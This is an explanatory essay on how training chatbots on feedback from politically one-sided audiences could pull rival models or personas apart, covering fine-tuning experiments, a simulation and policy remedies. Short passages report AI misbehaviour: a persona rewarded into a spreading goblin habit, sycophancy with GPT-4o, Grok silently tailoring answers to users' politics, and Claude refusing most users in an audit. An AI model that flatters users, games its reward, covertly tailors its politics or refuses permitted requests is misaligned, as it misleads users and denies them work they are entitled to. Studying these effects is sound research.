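In every run, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, the chance of this happening in all five runs for a given model would be 1 in 32.

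The copies disagreed often, but their politics didn't differ much. If 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans want stricter gun laws, an answer in favour of them has a Democratic margin of 50 points. Törnberg and colleagues' figures imply that, averaged over all the questions, the two copies' margins differed by only about 2.4 to 4.5 points after the stronger training. Many of their disagreements must have made little political difference or gone in the opposite direction to the average. Some may have been due to chance, since the researchers didn't train pairs of copies on the same audience to see how often they would disagree.

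In a stricter test, the researchers removed one subject area, such as foreign policy, from the training and then questioned the copies only about that area. The Qwen copies still gave different answers to 34–40% of questions, depending on the wording of the prompt, and kept most of their political difference. The Mistral copies differed in the expected direction mainly on economic policy and welfare. The GPT-OSS copies also gave different answers, but these split less consistently along party lines. So users who rate a model's answers about taxes might also change its answers about immigration, depending on the model.

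The experiment's feedback is more consistently partisan than what a real model would get. If 55% of Democrats prefer one option and 45% another, every simulated Democrat prefers the first. Real users disagree with others in their party, and they also rate answers for accuracy, tone and length. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones and answered multiple-choice questions instead of holding conversations.

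The audiences were also probably more one-sided than those of today's rival chatbots. In Heseltine and colleagues' experiment, the larger gap between the parties' choices was about 20 percentage points. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans chose between two chatbots, a gap of that size would make each chatbot's audience about 60% one party and 40% the other.

### What happens when models share feedback

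In another experiment, Törnberg and colleagues replaced part of each audience's feedback with feedback from the general population. They used an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and ran each version only once.

| Share of feedback from the general population | Questions on which the copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| All | 3.8% |

With fully pooled feedback, the copies learned from different random samples of the same population, so the remaining 3.8% is a rough estimate of how much they would disagree by chance. With 75% pooling, the feedback was about as one-sided as it would be from a 60/40 audience, so the 10% disagreement in that version may be a better guide to today's chatbots than the 32% figure, though it comes from a single run of a tiny model.

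A second experiment with the same model shows how much results can vary between single runs. The researchers gave the copies separate feedback from 10, 20 or 50 simulated users per question, and the copies disagreed on 20.6%, 26.9% and 32.9% of questions, respectively. The 20-user version had the same settings as the unpooled version in the table, but its disagreement rate was five points lower. This gap is small compared with the fall from 31.9% to 3.8% with pooling, so the benefit of pooling is probably real. But the gap is nearly as large as each increase in the second experiment, which weakens the evidence that differences grow with more feedback.

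### The simulation

To see what might happen when choices and training repeatedly affect each other, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds. Every user and model has a position on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). In each round, the appeal of a model to a user is:

appeal = −α × |*x* − *z*| + ρ, with ρ added only if the user chose the same model last time

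The model then updates:

new position = *z* + η × (*f* − *z*) − λ × *z*

- *x* is the user's position, which never changes, and *z* is the model's.
- α (alpha) is how much users care about political distance.
- ρ (rho) is the strength of habit.
- *f* is the average feedback from the model's current users, which reflects their positions plus some random noise.
- η (eta) is how strongly the model responds to that feedback.
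- λ (lambda) is how strongly the company pulls the model back to a neutral baseline at 0.

The chance that a user picks a model is *e* to the power of its appeal, divided by the sum of that quantity across all models.

A smaller example shows one round. Suppose there are two models, at −0.1 and 0.1, and equal numbers of users at −0.4 and 0.4. Ignore habit and noise, and use the simulation's standard values of α = 4, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01. For a user on the left, the left model is 0.3 away and the right model 0.5 away, so their appeals are −1.2 and −2.0. The chance of choosing the left model is 0.301 ÷ (0.301 + 0.135), or 69%. Users on the right choose it 31% of the time, so the average position of its users is 0.69 × (−0.4) + 0.31 × 0.4 = −0.152. Its new position is:

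−0.1 + 0.05 × (−0.152 + 0.1) − 0.01 × (−0.1) = −0.1016

The right model moves the same distance the other way, so the gap between the models grows from 0.2 to 0.2032. Small changes to the example can make the gap shrink instead.

| Version of the example | Gap after one round |
|---|---|
| Standard values | 0.2032 |
| Users care half as much about politics (α = 2) | 0.1959 |
| Users care half as much, but have settled into habits (ρ = 1.99) | 0.2015 |
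| Stronger pull to neutral (λ = 0.05) | 0.1952 |
| Both models learn from all users | 0.1880 |

Habit keeps each model's audience more one-sided than political distance alone would. In the third row, 67% of users on the left end up with the left model, compared with 60% without habit.

The full simulation behaves similarly. Differences between the models grow when users care enough about politics, and models respond strongly enough to feedback, to overcome the pull toward neutral. When the researchers randomly shuffled feedback among the models, the differences largely disappeared, even though users still chose by politics. Small initial differences also tended to last, with a correlation of 0.974 between the models' initial and final positions. A model that starts slightly to the right can therefore become the conservative one without anyone planning it.

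Whether this would happen depends heavily on α, which is hard to estimate because the same choices could come from users who care a lot about small differences between models or a little about large ones. Törnberg and colleagues get values of about 1, 2, 2 and 4 by combining each of the two party gaps from Heseltine and colleagues' experiment with each of two assumptions about how different the models seemed to users. In the two-model example without habit, a small gap grows only if α is above 3, so it would shrink under three of the four estimates. The full simulation also produces both outcomes across the plausible values of α.

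In the simulation's two-model example with standard values, the models stop moving apart at about −0.26 and 0.26, because each still has some users from the other side. Both remain more moderate than the typical user. But the simulated users never change their minds. If people became more extreme as their model moved toward them, their feedback could move the model further from the center.

Nobody has yet tested whether users would notice the differences this training produces. Törnberg and colleagues suggest letting people choose between the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies without telling them which is which. The copies differ politically by only a few points, so many people might not be able to tell them apart.

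### Why specialised models can get stuck

The spiral is a political case of a more general problem. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022), Dean, Curmei and colleagues studied services that retrain on their current users while users move to whichever service works best for them. They proved that the only stable outcome is for each group of users to end up with a single service.

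Having each service specialize in a different group of users can be efficient if the groups need different things. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) shows when this can fail users. In its model, users sometimes choose a service out of loyalty and otherwise pick the one that makes the fewest errors for them. If they choose out of loyalty at least half the time, a service can end up serving its own users perfectly and everyone else terribly, even though one model could have served everyone well. The service can't learn to serve outsiders because it never gets data from them, and outsiders avoid it because it serves them badly.

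The proposed remedy is for services to learn from their rivals' answers as well as from their own users. In tests on film ratings, census records and product reviews, this closed the accuracy gap left by ordinary training. It works when the rival is a known market leader or when most rivals are good. On a factual question, a conservative chatbot could learn this way from a rival with a broader audience. On a question of values, copying the rival's answer would make the chatbot more like its rival but not necessarily better.

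### Whether chatbots are drifting apart

Chatbots with a conservative reputation show little sign so far of having drifted far from the others. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test of six models. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but 40% of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments, a larger share than contained only right-leaning ones. Gab's Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Arya had looked far more conservative in the Brookings quizzes, so its politics may depend on whether it has to pick an option or can answer freely.

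The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their answers. If so, the industry may already be doing something like what Narang and colleagues recommend, and the similarities that come from shared training data may outweigh the differences that come from users' feedback.

The clearest political shifts seem to come from owners, who can make a chatbot partisan without waiting for users' feedback. In July 2025, Grok's reply to a user on X gave misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Elon Musk apologised for the "idiotic response", and the next day's version gave low birth rates instead, according to Brookings. In the Post's test, Grok's position on trans rights was also exclusively right-leaning and matched Musk's.

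The chatbots with the strongest political reputations have fairly small audiences. In February 2026, 44% of US adults said they used ChatGPT and 24% Gemini, compared with 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Most chatbot users therefore use large, general-purpose ones, which probably have politically mixed audiences.

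Audiences can change quickly, though. At the end of that month, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its limits on military use of Claude, and President Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company". Claude then overtook ChatGPT in US app downloads, while some social media users urged people to abandon ChatGPT over OpenAI's own Pentagon deal (Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026)). Download figures don't show the new users' politics, but the episode also suggests that people choose chatbots partly by reputation.

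### One model that adapts to each user

A single model could also learn to answer each party differently. Törnberg and colleagues trained one copy of each model on balanced feedback that labelled every user as a Democrat or a Republican. Mistral then gave the two parties different answers to 19–24% of new questions, but Qwen did so for only 3–4%. In the earlier experiment, the Qwen copies had diverged most and the Mistral copies least. This reversal could be a coincidence, because there was only one run per model.

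Some commercial systems already respond differently to users depending on their politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* used scripted users who were identical except for their politics. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers, even on gun control, which the users hadn't mentioned. Claude refused to answer most users. It engaged more with conservatives but didn't accommodate them.

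Silent personalization might therefore reduce the pressure for rival models to diverge, because people with different politics could keep using the same model. A viewpoint menu could have the same effect, but users would know that the model's answers were being tailored.

### Whether the spiral could happen on a menu

A menu inside one product needn't push its personas further apart, even if people choose among them almost entirely by politics. If the personas differ only in their instructions, as in Hall's prototype, users' choices can't change them unless the company decides to rewrite the instructions.

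The risk would be greater if a company trained each persona on ratings from the people who chose it, because the audiences could be one-sided. Figures from He and colleagues on their two fact-checking bots imply that, with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and no moderates, 71% of the left-leaning bot's users would be liberal and 85% of the right-leaning bot's would be conservative. These shares are fairly close to the 90% used in the fine-tuning experiments, which seems extreme for rival chatbots.

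Training personas separately might also affect people who never select one. ChatGPT once offered a selectable "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI unknowingly rewarded for metaphors about goblins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the personality wrote 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, such mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers written with it. The habit reappeared in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy option, after earlier models' answers ended up in its training data.

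Political habits might spread in the same way. If a company rewarded a progressive persona for using certain arguments or loaded terms, those arguments and terms could start to appear in the neutral default. The effects of a conservative and a progressive persona might partly cancel out, but not if one had many more users. The goblin case involved a habit of style, so we can only guess whether political positions would spread too. A company could check by testing its neutral default before and after training the personas.

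Pooling feedback would help keep personas from drifting apart, but it could also defeat the purpose of a menu. A conservative persona trained to please everyone would gradually stop being conservative. The company would do better to write down a fixed outlook for each persona and use pooled ratings only to improve qualities both sides value, such as clarity and accuracy. In the simulation, this would mean pulling each persona back to its own written position instead of to 0.

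A company could still use conservatives' ratings to train a conservative persona if it asked them whether they accept the persona's reasons, since a thumbs-up might only mean that they enjoyed agreeing. Simple ratings might not push personas far toward flattery, because Conlon and Schwardmann found little demand for more sycophancy than ordinary chatbots already offer, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests they could.

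The effect of pooling also depends on whose feedback is used. Törnberg and colleagues used a survey of the general population, but a company would probably use feedback from its own customers. If most of those customers were liberal, pooling could keep the personas from drifting apart but shift them all to the left. The company could avoid this by giving each side's ratings equal weight, though it would then have to decide which sides to include.

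Rival companies would find this harder because no single company controls all the feedback. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data, common tests and independent audits, but acknowledge that companies want to protect their data and make their products distinctive. A company that markets its chatbot by its politics has little reason to make it more like a competitor's. A menu might attract some of that company's customers, since a conservative could get a conservative answer without leaving ChatGPT. The menu would do less to attract people who had left because of their opinion of OpenAI.
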